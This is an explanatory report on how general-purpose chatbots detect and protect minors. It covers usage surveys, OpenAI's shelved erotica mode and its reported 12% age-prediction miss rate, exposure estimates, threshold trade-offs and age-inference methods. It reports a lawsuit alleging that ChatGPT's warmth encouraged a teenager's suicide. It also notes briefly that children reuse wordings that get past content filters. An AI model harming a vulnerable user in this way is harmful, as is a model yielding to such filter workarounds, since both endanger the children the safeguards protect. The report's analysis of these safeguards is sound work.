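# Safeguards and monitoring for minors using general-purpose AI chatbots

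## Which minors use general-purpose chatbots, and what are they to be protected from?

A general-purpose chatbot is an AI system that converses on almost any subject, rather than one built for companionship or a single task. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and others include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Adults and minors (people under 18) use the same product, and the company usually does not know which of them is typing. A 12-year-old might ask for help with fractions, and a 40-year-old might ask for an erotic short story. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If one in twenty were a minor, that would be more than 50 million children. Safeguards for minors are the measures a developer takes to identify which users are children and give them a more restricted, more closely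 monitored service.

### How many minors use chatbots

In the United States, 67% of children aged 9 to 17 have used an AI chatbot. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports this figure from a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. Among those aged 9 to 12, 58% had tried a chatbot, compared with 77% of those aged 16 and 17. When asked which AI they use most often, 40% of all the children named ChatGPT and 24% named one of Google's AI products. The share who use ChatGPT at all is probably higher than 40%, since a child who mostly reads Google's search summaries may still open ChatGPT now and then.

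A second Common Sense Media survey, of 1,211 children, gives a lower figure for the youngest. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October by the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute, puts the share at just under half for ages 9 to 12, and still 36% for 9-year-olds. The wording may explain the gap, since the October summary refers to AI use in free time, and the March survey found that school devices are the second most common way to access AI.

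Among American teenagers aged 13 to 17, 64% use chatbots, 59% use ChatGPT and about 30% use a chatbot every day. These figures come from a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers, reported in ETCentric's *Pew Research*.

All of these figures depend on what children remember and are willing to admit. To avoid relying on self-reports, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, used tracking software for *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026). The software recorded what 701 children aged 8 to 14 did on their phones, tablets or computers for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. A third of them visited ChatGPT at least once: 16% of those aged 8 and 9, 35% of those aged 10 to 12, and 48% of those aged 13 and 14. Other general-purpose chatbots reached far fewer of the children, including Microsoft's Copilot (6%), Gemini (5%) and xAI's Grok (2%). For ages 15 to 17,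 Ofcom relies on a separate panel, in which 60% visited ChatGPT in November 2025, about twice the adult share of 31%.

Use was also uneven in the British data. The average young visitor spent about an hour on ChatGPT over the month, but the heaviest quarter averaged nearly four hours and the lightest quarter less than a minute.

Tracking also measures use imperfectly. Ofcom counts any visit longer than one second, even one that stops at a log-in page, which inflates the figure. The software could not track use on school computers or Chromebooks, or use of chatbots built into other apps, such as Snapchat's My AI, so the figure also misses some use.

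Parents' reports are a poor measure of how often minors use chatbots. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while the parents' estimate was 26%.

Companies count accounts, which produces yet another estimate. ChatGPT works without sign-up, and Google lets people use some features of Gemini's web version without signing in, so a child can use either regularly without appearing in account statistics. A child who entered a false birth year or uses a parent's log-in appears as an adult, and a teenager with two accounts is counted twice. The time frames also differ, because surveys often ask whether a child has *ever* used a chatbot, while companies tend to report weekly users. Finally,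 a company's count of minors includes only those it has recognised, so the worse it is at recognising them, the lower its count.

### What the companies' terms say

The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require ChatGPT users to be at least 13 or the age at which their country lets them consent to the service, and anyone under 18 needs a parent's or guardian's permission. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK, also require teenagers to ask the parent to read the terms. Neither document describes any check that the parent has agreed.

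Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps* sets the minimum age at 13 (or the applicable age in the user's country) for personal and school accounts and 18 for work accounts. Younger children can use Gemini if a parent turns it on through Family Link, Google's app for supervising a child's account, but Google does not offer this in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Gemini Under 13* describes this version as the first major chatbot intended for that age group. Google's help pages partly conflict, since the page with the age rules still says that accounts under Family Link cannot open the Gemini web app.

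Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18, or older where local law demands it, so any minor using Claude is breaking its terms. OpenAI and Google accept teenagers as customers and therefore have to decide what to show them. Claude was not among the ten AI services that Ofcom's young panel visited most. The age rule may be part of the reason, or Claude may be less popular with children.

A minimum age in the terms of service does little to keep children out. Roughly one in six British 8- and 9-year-olds visited ChatGPT within a month, although they were four or five years below its minimum age.

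### The harms at issue

The first risk is explicit content, meaning sexually explicit text, images, audio or role-play that a service would restrict to adults. A chatbot can produce it on request, in any quantity and to the user's taste, and some adults want it. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI later shelved the plan. If it had gone ahead, any child the system mistakenly verified as an adult could have obtained the same material.

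It is hard to say how often children now encounter such content. In the March survey by Common Sense Media, 17% of the children who use chatbots said that one had told or shown them something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age", and 8% said it had happened more than once. Only a third of those children told a trusted adult about the most recent time. Common Sense Media did not ask what the chatbot had said or shown, which could have been sex, gore or swearing, so the 17% figure does not measure how many children have been exposed to explicit content.

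Evidence about the effects is weaker still. Most research on minors and sexual material concerns pornographic pictures and video. Jochen Peter and Patti Valkenburg's 2016 review, *Adolescents and Pornography*, covered twenty years of this research and found that teenagers who used pornography tended to hold more permissive sexual attitudes and to commit and experience more sexual aggression. However, most of the studies surveyed teenagers only once, and the review concluded that they could not establish cause. They also all predate chatbots that can write fluent sexual text. Such text may affect a 13-year-old less than video does, or it may affect them more because the chatbot remembers their name and adapts to each reply. The older studies cannot settle this, so the case for keeping explicit chatbot text from minors rests for now more on caution and long-standing rules about adult material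 than on any measured effect.

Romantic or dependent relationships with a chatbot are the next concern. Most minors do not use chatbots this way. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that teenagers' most common uses were searching for information (57%) and schoolwork (54%), while 12% had sought emotional support or advice. In the UK, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 11% of those aged 8 to 17 have used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The figure was higher in the American children's survey, which used a broader question. Of the children who use AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understands them better than most people do.

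The risks appear stronger in apps built for companionship. A third of American teenagers in a Common Sense Media study said that something an AI companion had said or done made them uncomfortable, Connecticut Public (2025) reported. In the French survey, half of the regular users of companion apps had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers. Galissaire points out that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out such apps, and Common Sense Media gives the same caveat about its finding that lonelier children use AI more.

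Another risk is harmful advice on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's conversational warmth had encouraged him. This is an allegation, and a single case cannot show how common such harm is, but developers act on the risk because the possible harm is so severe. They cannot simply block the subject, because a chatbot that refused to discuss it might leave some lonely children with nobody to ask. Nearly half of the lonely children in the Common Sense Media survey who had discussed their feelings with AI said that a chatbot had referred them to mental health resources.

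Sexual images of children harm the child depicted, who may never have used the chatbot. The person requesting the image may be an adult, or a classmate with a photograph from social media. Knowing the user's age hardly helps, so developers have to block these requests for everyone.

### The chain of safeguards

Most of the protection against the other harms depends on a sequence of steps, the first of which is recognising that the user is a minor. *Age assurance* means any way of doing this, from asking for a birth date to checking a passport. OpenAI uses, among other things, a model that predicts age from how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how they use the service, what they talk about and what age they gave.

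Once the developer knows or suspects that an account belongs to a minor, it applies restricted settings, or a *teen mode*, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens. One setting in OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* is a safe search that hides explicit links by default. Next, software filters the answers, so a request for a sex scene is refused. Other software scans the conversation for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. If it finds any, the last step is to alert a parent with a linked account, a human reviewer at the company or, in an emergency, the authorities.

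The first step matters most because the others depend on it. If the system mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, it applies the adult settings and filter, and there is probably no linked parent to alert.

Recognising a minor and filtering an answer are both tasks for a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, usually by giving each input a score and comparing it with a threshold. Similarly, a shop assistant might sell beer without checking identity cards, refusing anyone who looks younger than 18. Suppose 100 people try to buy beer, 10 of them minors. Three of the minors look 18 or older, so the assistant serves them. These are false negatives, or *missed minors*, and the miss rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Five of the 90 adults look younger than 18, so the assistant refuses them. These are false positives, or *misclassified adults*.

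If the manager now raises the threshold and tells the assistant to refuse anyone who looks younger than 25, perhaps only one minor gets through, but 40 adults leave angry. The assistant is no better at guessing ages, so the shop has only traded one error for the other. The shop must judge how many refused adults are worth one missed minor, and the assistant's skill at guessing ages can't settle that. The same trade-off arises when a classifier screens messages. A stricter filter blocks more explicit answers, but also more of the answers a 15-year-old needs about contraception.

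To reduce both errors at once, the shop needs better evidence of age than a customer's appearance. It can ask for identity cards, but then the 90 adults have to show theirs too.

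## How many children does a given error rate expose to explicit content?

OpenAI planned an adult mode that would have let adults receive erotic text from ChatGPT, but never released it. Press reports about the plan said how many minors use ChatGPT and how often its age-recognition system mistakes minors for adults, two figures that chatbot companies rarely disclose. These figures can be used to roughly estimate how many children an error rate puts at risk, but the estimate also requires several numbers that nobody outside the companies has.

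### The plan for adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" once OpenAI had rolled out "age-gating more fully", according to Butts in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT will soon allow ‘erotica’ for adults in major policy shift*. Until then, OpenAI had prohibited erotica in most contexts, although a rule change in February 2025 had already allowed some written erotica, as Nolan (2025) points out in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, Altman's post surprised the company's employees. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of experts to advise it on wellbeing and AI.

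OpenAI briefed that council in January 2026, and its members unanimously opposed the plan. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to access the erotica. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it would go ahead. It limited the plan to text and continued to prohibit erotic images, voice and video.

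In the same month OpenAI began rolling out its age-prediction model, on which adult mode would have relied to keep children out.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the model had "at one point" treated about 12% of minors as adults, and that around 100 million minors were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. The second claim is true of any classifier, but the first is hard to assess because OpenAI gave no figure for those standards. In the reply as Engadget reported it, OpenAI neither disputed the 12% figure nor offered a newer one.

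By then OpenAI had already postponed the launch. In a 9 March statement quoted by Futurism, the company said that it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users and that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month, the Financial Times broke the news that OpenAI had shelved the launch, and AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that the plan was on hold indefinitely. OpenAI said that it first wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments.

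The age check's error rate was only one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving erotica in ChatGPT. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) lists minors' access among the company's concerns, alongside investors' alarm at the sexual images that people had made with Grok. Some staff doubted that erotica fitted the company's mission, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Engineers also had a problem that a perfect age check would not have solved. Models trained on sexual material sometimes produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

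On 6 September 2026, the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan still had no release date and that ChatGPT's ordinary restrictions still applied to requests for erotica. OpenAI does not appear to have revived the plan since.

The miss rate still matters. In August 2026 OpenAI began giving its teen mode to every user under 18 that it "can detect" (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Minors it misses go without protections that, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), cover sexual, romantic and violent role-play, depictions of self-harm and extreme dieting.

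### What the 12% and the 100 million measure

The 12% is a miss rate, so it covers only errors about minors. Axios refers to an error rate "exceeding 10%" without saying which users it covers, and The Next Web applies a figure of about 10% to all users, saying the model could misclassify one in ten of them.

The overall error rate can differ greatly from the miss rate, the share of minors whom the model treats as adults. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*. If 100 million were minors, about 800 million were adults. A model that classified everyone as an adult would then have an overall error rate of 11%, but it would miss every minor. An overall error rate of 10%, or 90 million mistakes, could mean that the model misses 90 million minors and restricts no adults, or that it catches every minor and wrongly restricts 90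 million adults. Assessing a model therefore requires both the miss rate, to measure the effect on children, and the false-positive rate, the share of adults whom the model treats as minors.

It is also unclear when the 12% was measured. "At one point" could refer to an early version that OpenAI has since improved, and the company says it keeps refining the model. Neither Engadget nor The Decoder says whether the figure came from a laboratory test or from live accounts, or how cautious the model's settings were at the time.

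Engadget describes the 100 million as "teens" and The Decoder as "underage users", so it is unclear whether the count includes children under 13. The figure is about one in nine of ChatGPT's users at the time, roughly twice the one in twenty assumed for illustration in the previous section. It is also unclear how the 100 million were counted. If the count includes only the minors whom OpenAI had recognised, and the model recognises 88% of minors, the true total would be nearly 114 million and the number missed nearly 14 million. ChatGPT has since grown to more than a billion weekly users. The calculations below use 100 million and 12% because they are the only reported figures, but both could be far from today's values.

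### From missed minors to exposed minors

Multiplying the two figures gives 12 million minors whom ChatGPT would treat as adults in a given week. Engadget concluded that the error rate "would have translated to millions of minors accessing erotic chats". The Decoder wrote, more carefully, that it could give millions of teenagers *access* to them. Minors with access to erotica don't necessarily read it, and most of those 12 million would have been using ChatGPT for something else. At an April 2026 meeting with European child-safety organisations, OpenAI said that learning was the most common reason for young people to use ChatGPT (Better Internet for Kids, 2026).

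The 12 million is thus an upper limit on the number of children exposed in a week because of a mistake about their age. To estimate the actual number, one needs two more factors:

*exposed minors = minors using the service × miss rate × share who ask for or meet explicit content × chance that the product supplies it*

All four factors must cover the same period, here a week. The third includes children who ask for a sex scene and children who come across one without asking, such as when a romance they are writing with the chatbot moves toward one. The fourth depends on what the product allows and how well its filters work.

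No reliable figure exists for the third factor, so the rest of this section assumes that 5% of minors ask for explicit content in a given week. The true share could easily be 1% or 20%. The 17% from the Common Sense Media survey cannot be used here because it covers unsuitable content of any kind.

Suppose first that OpenAI had launched adult mode and that it complied with every request from users it took for adults. Each week, 600,000 minors mistaken for adults would then receive explicit text (100 million × 12% × 5% × 100%).

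The filters in teen mode sometimes fail, which exposes recognised minors too. If the filters fail for 1% of the recognised minors who ask for explicit text, another 44,000 would receive it (88 million × 5% × 1%), bringing the total to 644,000.

Suppose instead that the product bars explicit content for everyone, and that the filter again fails for 1% of the minors who ask. All 100 million minors face the same filter, so the estimate is 100 million × 5% × 1%, or 50,000 a week, and does not depend on the miss rate. About 6,000 of the 50,000 would be missed minors, but being missed would not have raised their risk.

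The estimates move in step with the assumed share who ask:

| Share of minors who ask in a week (assumed) | Missed minors exposed, with adult mode | Recognised minors exposed, with adult mode | All minors exposed, with explicit content barred for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120,000 | 8,800 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 600,000 | 44,000 | 50,000 |
| 20% | 2.4 million | 176,000 | 200,000 |

The absolute numbers are uncertain because they vary twentyfold with the guessed share of minors who ask for explicit content. The ratio between the two policies is more reliable because that share cancels out. Under these assumptions, adult mode exposes about thirteen times as many minors as a general ban. Better age prediction would narrow the gap slowly. Even with a miss rate of 1%, adult mode would expose about 99,500 minors a week, twice as many as the ban.

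The ratio could change under different assumptions. If the filter failed for 10% of those who ask instead of 1%, it would expose 500,000 minors a week under a ban, and the miss rate would matter much less. Real products also rarely treat all users identically. ChatGPT's filters are stricter in teen mode than for adults, so a minor mistaken for an adult is somewhat worse off even while erotica is unavailable.

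Adult mode might also have had a second age check. Altman had promised erotica for *verified* adults, which suggests some kind of check, but The Next Web describes a system that relied on age prediction instead of identity documents. If users had needed to show an identity document to unlock erotica, many of the 12 million would have failed that check, and the formula would need a fifth factor for the share of missed minors who get past it. If half of them did, the 600,000 would fall to 300,000.

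### Which minors the model misses

The formula multiplies the average miss rate by the average share of minors who ask for explicit content. This is correct only if the minors who ask are as easy to recognise as those who don't, and they are probably harder to recognise.

One reason is that minors who want explicit content have a motive to lie about their age, which OpenAI's model takes into account. A 15-year-old who wants erotica, and knows that ChatGPT reserves it for adults, has much more to gain by claiming to be 22 than one who wants help with chemistry. The same child might also borrow a parent's account, where years of adult use would make the model more likely to classify the child as an adult.

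Age probably works in the same direction. A 17-year-old must be harder than a 13-year-old to tell from an 18-year-old by behaviour, and older teenagers are more likely than younger ones to look for sexual material. If so, the missed minors are older on average than the rest, so a larger share of them will ask for explicit content, though their exposure is somewhat less alarming.

Suppose the model misses 30% of the minors who ask for explicit content and about 11% of the others, which keeps the published overall miss rate at 12%. With adult mode, the number of missed minors exposed in a week would be 100 million × 5% × 30%, or 1.5 million instead of 600,000. If the model missed every minor who asks, the number would be 5 million, and the overall miss rate would still be 12%.

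However, teenagers may ask about sex in ways that reveal their age, which would lower the miss rate among those who ask. OpenAI has said that topics of conversation are among its signals. If a user asks whether a teacher can see their search history and then requests a sex scene, that is fairly good evidence that the user is a minor. The motive to lie about age seems likely to outweigh this effect, but that is a judgement, and settling it would take a test on accounts of known age.

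### How the risk builds up over time

Children use chatbots for years, so a risk that is tiny in any one conversation can become considerable. Suppose that each conversation carries a 0.1% chance of explicit content. The chance that a conversation contains none is 99.9%. The chance that two conversations in a row contain none is 99.9% × 99.9%, and so on. In general, if *p* is the risk per conversation and *n* the number of conversations, the chance of at least one exposure is:

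*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 0.1%, a child who has 200 conversations, about four a week for a year, has an 18% chance of encountering explicit content at least once. After 1,000 conversations, the chance is 63%. A developer could truthfully describe its filter as 99.9% reliable per conversation even if nearly one in five regular young users encountered explicit content within a year.

This calculation wrongly assumes that every conversation carries the same risk, independent of earlier ones. Children who never raise the subject have a risk close to zero each time. Once a child has found a wording that gets past the filter, they can use it again. If an age-prediction model has misclassified a child as an adult, it will probably do so again in the next conversation, because the account and the child's habits are the same.

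Suppose, for example, that 99% of minors face no risk and the remaining 1% face a 10% risk in every conversation. The average risk per conversation is still 0.1%. After 200 conversations, however, only about 1% of minors have been exposed to explicit content, compared with the 18% that the formula gives. Those children have been exposed about twenty times each, on average.

When some children run a higher risk than others, putting the average risk into the formula overstates how many children ever see explicit content and doesn't show how often some of them see it. A count of explicit answers doesn't show how many children saw them or how often, since 20 million answers could mean one each for 20 million children or twenty each for a million.

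If filters fail for 50,000 minors a week, the number exposed over a year could be anywhere from 50,000 (the same children every week) to 2.6 million (different children every week). The true number is presumably in between. If the exposures are concentrated in a few accounts, developers could prevent most of them by watching for repeated attempts, but if they are scattered across many accounts, only a better filter will help.

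If the model misses the same 12 million minors all year, adult mode can expose no more than 12 million through that mistake, even though multiplying 600,000 by 52 weeks gives 31 million. If the model's classifications of accounts keep changing, more minors will have adult settings at some point, but each will have them for less time.

### The cost of catching more minors

OpenAI could quickly lower the miss rate, the share of minors classified as adults, by setting the model to classify more users as minors, but this would also restrict more adults. Because ChatGPT has about eight adult users for every minor, the same error rate affects about eight times as many adults as minors.

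At a false-positive rate of 5%, the model would put 40 million of the 800 million adults above in teen mode, alongside the 88 million minors it correctly catches. Adults would then hold 31% of the 128 million restricted accounts. If the model were wrong about 12% of adults, as it reportedly was about minors, it would restrict 96 million adults, more than the number of minors in teen mode.

The table below compares three thresholds. Only the 12% comes from reporting. The other rates are invented, but the pattern is typical of classifiers.

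| Threshold | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Missed minors | Misclassified adults | Adults' share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 25% | 2% | 25 million | 16 million | 18% |
| Middle | 12% | 5% | 12 million | 40 million | 31% |
| Strict | 4% | 15% | 4 million | 120 million | 56% |

Going from the middle setting to the strict one would protect 8 million more minors and restrict 80 million more adults, or ten adults for each minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what teen mode removes and how easily an adult can turn it off. Many adults would never notice if it removed only erotic role-play, but broader limits might soon affect a novelist writing about a massacre or an adult with questions about their own eating disorder.

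OpenAI says that when it is "not confident about someone's age" it applies the safer settings, which amounts to a fairly strict threshold, though it has not disclosed how strict. Adults can leave teen mode by sending a selfie to Persona, a company that checks ages and identities, and some have had to do so. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were being put in teen mode after the rollout, and that some regarded having to verify their age this way as an invasion of their privacy. TechRadar gave no rate, so the complaints show that false positives happen but not how common they are.

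The selfie also gives minors another route to adult settings. If 10% of the 88 million recognised minors try it and the check wrongly passes 5% of those, 440,000 more minors would get adult settings. Both percentages are assumptions, but any appeal process raises the miss rate above the model's own, so the rate after appeals is the one that matters.

A company is more likely to hear about adults wrongly placed in teen mode than about minors wrongly given adult settings. A 40-year-old in teen mode can complain and send a selfie to correct the error, while a misclassified 14-year-old has no reason to report it and may prefer the adult settings. Complaints alone would therefore push a company towards a more lenient threshold, even if its model were missing millions of children. The company has to look for the missed minors itself, for example by testing the model on accounts whose owners' ages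 it has established some other way.

### What no company has published

Nobody outside the companies can replace the assumptions above with measurements. OpenAI's announcement of age prediction contains no error rates, and the 12% figure became public only through press reports. No chatbot company has published a current miss rate together with the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Outsiders can learn little from either rate alone, because a company can make one as low as it likes by letting the other rise. They would also need the miss rate for each age, because missing 12% of 13-year-olds is worse than missing 12% of 17-year-olds.

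The number of minors is nearly as uncertain, because no company has published a count that corrects for those it fails to recognise. Companies also haven't published the share of minors who ask for explicit content, or who receive it without asking.

The closest available evidence on how likely the product is to supply explicit content comes from the safety tests OpenAI runs on new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model followed the company's rules for teenagers better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in six areas, including sexual content. However, the scores cannot be used in the formula, because OpenAI built the tests from some of its hardest real conversations and warns that the results do not estimate how often failures occur in typical use. OpenAI also ran the tests with the protections for minors switched on, so the scores apply only to children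 whom ChatGPT has recognised as minors.

No company has published how many children account for these exposures or how often the same child comes back. Nobody has reported the miss rate among minors who seek explicit content, either. Depending on that rate, the weekly estimate with adult mode could range from 600,000 children to several million, even if the overall miss rate stayed at 12%.

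## How does a chatbot guess a user's age from behaviour, and how often is it wrong?

Age prediction, which regulators often call *age inference*, uses behaviour and account data instead of documents or photographs. A company can therefore apply it to every account, including those of children who entered a false birth date. The only public figure for how often ChatGPT's age prediction fails is the 12% miss rate from press reports. A study of synthetic conversations and two British regulators' inquiries into online platforms provide better-documented evidence, but none of it measures a chatbot in everyday use.

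### From signals to settings

OpenAI's model guesses a user's age from signals such as the hours of use and the topics of conversation. Each signal is weak evidence. An adult may ask about quadratic equations because their daughter has a test, and many 15-year-olds are awake at two in the morning.

OpenAI has not disclosed how its model combines the signals. Such classifiers usually learn from accounts whose owners' ages the developer already knows. Training adjusts how much each signal counts until the scores separate the known minors from the known adults as well as possible. The model then gives every other account a score, such as the estimated probability that its owner is under 18.

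A simplified calculation shows how weak signals add up. If one user in nine is a minor, as the reported figures for ChatGPT imply, the odds that a new user is a minor are 1 to 8, or 11%. Suppose that homework questions are six times as common among minors as among adults. Once the user asks one, the odds rise to 6 to 8 (43%). Suppose the user is also never active during school hours, a pattern twice as common among minors. The odds are now 12 to 8 (60%). But the user gave an adult birth date, which is only a quarter as common among minors, and that brings the odds down to 3 to 8 (27%). In general:

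*odds after the signals = odds before × ratio for signal 1 × ratio for signal 2 × …*

These ratios are invented. Real signals also overlap, since the people who ask about homework are often the same people who are in class all morning, so a trained model would not simply multiply the ratios. The example does show why a false birth date can lower a child's score without determining how the account is classified. This account would keep adult settings with a threshold of 50% but go into teen mode with a threshold of 25%.

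When an account crosses the threshold, it stays open but gets the teen restrictions, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age, which an adult can do with a selfie or an identity document. Once a user passes the check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account. Adults therefore don't have to prove their age twice, but if a minor passes, OpenAI can no longer use the child's later behaviour to correct the mistake.

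Predictions can also change over time. ChatGPT may move an account into teen mode after months on adult settings, so a minor whom the model initially missed may later lose those settings. It can also move an account out of teen mode if it "determines" that the user is 18 or older. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a new prediction is enough or whether the user must verify their age.

### When there is too little to go on

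A new account has almost no history, so in the example above its score would stay at 11%, the share of minors among all users, whatever the user's age. OpenAI says that it applies the safer settings when it has "incomplete information". Taken literally, this would put nearly every new adult user in teen mode for a while, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much information is enough. A reader commenting on Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* asked how many prompts the model needs before it can reach a reliable conclusion.

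The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, questioned four online platforms that predict users' ages. According to the ICO's *Annex* on the subject, most of them rely on the age the user gave if the prediction is inconclusive, and only one treats the user as a minor. Relying on the stated age misses children who lied about their age, the group that age prediction is supposed to catch.

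Predicting a user's age also takes time. The ICO found that, among platforms that used prediction to tailor what users see, the quickest model took at least 4.2 days to assign an age, and some models had no maximum time. If a platform uses the stated age until then, a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 has adult settings for at least four days. The wait may be longer for a child who rarely logs in, because some models take longer when they have less activity to analyse.

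Age is even harder to guess when users are logged out. OpenAI describes its signals as "linked to your account", and someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has no account to link them to. The developer can either give all logged-out visitors restricted settings or accept that it has hardly any idea how old they are.

### How Google, Anthropic and Meta do it

Google's age-estimation model uses people's searches and the categories of video they have watched on YouTube (Brooks, 2025, *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*). It also uses how long the account has existed, according to a YouTube support page quoted in BGR's *Google Will Use AI To Determine If You're A Teen*. Google could therefore have years of evidence about someone who opens Gemini for the first time. However, Brooks, a Google vice-president, lists changes to YouTube, Maps, advertising and the Google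 Play store, but does not mention Gemini. Users whom the model wrongly classifies as minors can upload a selfie or an identity document. Brooks says the system had "worked well" in other countries before its American launch, but gives no figures.

Anthropic bars minors from Claude, so it uses detection to remove them. *Age assurance on Claude* describes a system that disables accounts that show "indicators of minor activity", but does not list the indicators. Account holders can appeal through the age-checking company Yoti and get their accounts back if they pass. In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) still described Claude's age limit as relying on self-reporting by users.

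If Anthropic mistakes an adult for a minor, that person loses all access to Claude until they pass the check, whereas an adult misclassified by ChatGPT can still use it for tasks such as writing a cover letter. This gives Anthropic a reason to wait for stronger evidence before it acts, which would let more minors through, but it is not known whether Anthropic does this.

Meta predicts age on Instagram and Facebook, where it has evidence that a chatbot developer usually lacks. Its software looks for birthday greetings and mentions of school grades in posts, comments and profiles, according to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026). In some countries it also scans photos and videos for signs of age, though Meta says it does not identify the people in them. Other clues, reported in Ortutay's *Amid legal battles, social media companies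 are trying harder to know which...* (2026), include who a person's friends are and when they log in, since someone who is always offline during school hours is probably at school.

If Meta suspects that a user is under 13, it deactivates the account until the user proves otherwise. If it suspects that someone who gave an adult birth date is a teenager, it applies its teenage settings. Meta says it has moved millions of accounts to these settings. That number doesn't measure accuracy, because some of those accounts may belong to adults and nobody knows how many teenagers the system has missed.

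None of the four companies gives an error rate in these descriptions. The platforms that answered the ICO's questions also supplied no error rates, accuracy thresholds or explanation of how they had chosen those thresholds.

Meta may soon have to measure its errors. In August 2026 it agreed to a settlement with nearly every US state that includes outside audits of its age checks and, Ortutay reports, specific goals for "false positives". The settlement uses this term for minors whom Meta mistakes for adults, called missed minors in this report. According to *Getting to yes on safe social media for teens*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the count leaves out minors who get round the age checks. Meta could therefore meet its goal even if many teenagers tricked the system and kept adult settings.

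### What a study of chat text found

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested how much a conversation alone reveals about age, using 8,328 synthetic dialogues in Chinese. They based about half on anonymised requests for psychological help and the rest on the topics of school textbooks and adult courses. Speakers clearly stated their stage of life in the training dialogues but never did so in the 1,665 test dialogues, where the software had to rely on hints such as a school timetable or a rent payment.

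Zhang and colleagues report *precision*, the share of speakers classified as minors who are minors, and *recall*, the share of minors the software identifies. The table shows their results converted into the two error rates used in this report.

| Method | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-RoBERTa, a language model trained on the dialogues | 36% | 31% |
| Aegis-Guard, a content-safety model retrained to recognise minors | 47% | 6% |
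| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a detailed prompt | 12% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with added evidence checks | 10% | 6% |

The best system used the same Gemini model as the one above it in the table, but with a stricter procedure. It had to quote the words that supported its conclusion and work out whom they were about, because a mother may mention her son's exams and a 30-year-old may recall being bullied at school. It also compared each conversation with up to three similar ones from the training set. With these steps, the false-positive rate fell by about two thirds and the miss rate by about a fifth.

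Even the best result would look worse on a real chatbot, because half of the speakers in the test were minors. On a chatbot with 100 million minors and 800 million adults, the same error rates would put about 90 million minors and 50 million adults in teen mode. Adults would hold about 35% of the restricted accounts, compared with 6% in the test.

It is unclear whether the error rates would be higher or lower on real conversations. They could be lower because Zhang and colleagues chose adults who are easy to mistake for minors, such as university students, and left out account history, which a company can use. But each test dialogue was written to contain some evidence of age, whereas a real 14-year-old may type only "fix my essay" and paste in the text. The researchers caution that their results do not establish how the method would perform on a live platform.

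People find the task difficult too. Fifty adults in their twenties read 40 of the dialogues, most of them chosen to be hard, and judged 72.6% correctly. On the five dialogues that Zhang and colleagues classed as boundary cases, the readers were right 54.8% of the time, barely better than chance. Five dialogues are too few for a firm estimate, but the readers' difficulty suggests that some conversations do not contain enough evidence of the user's age.

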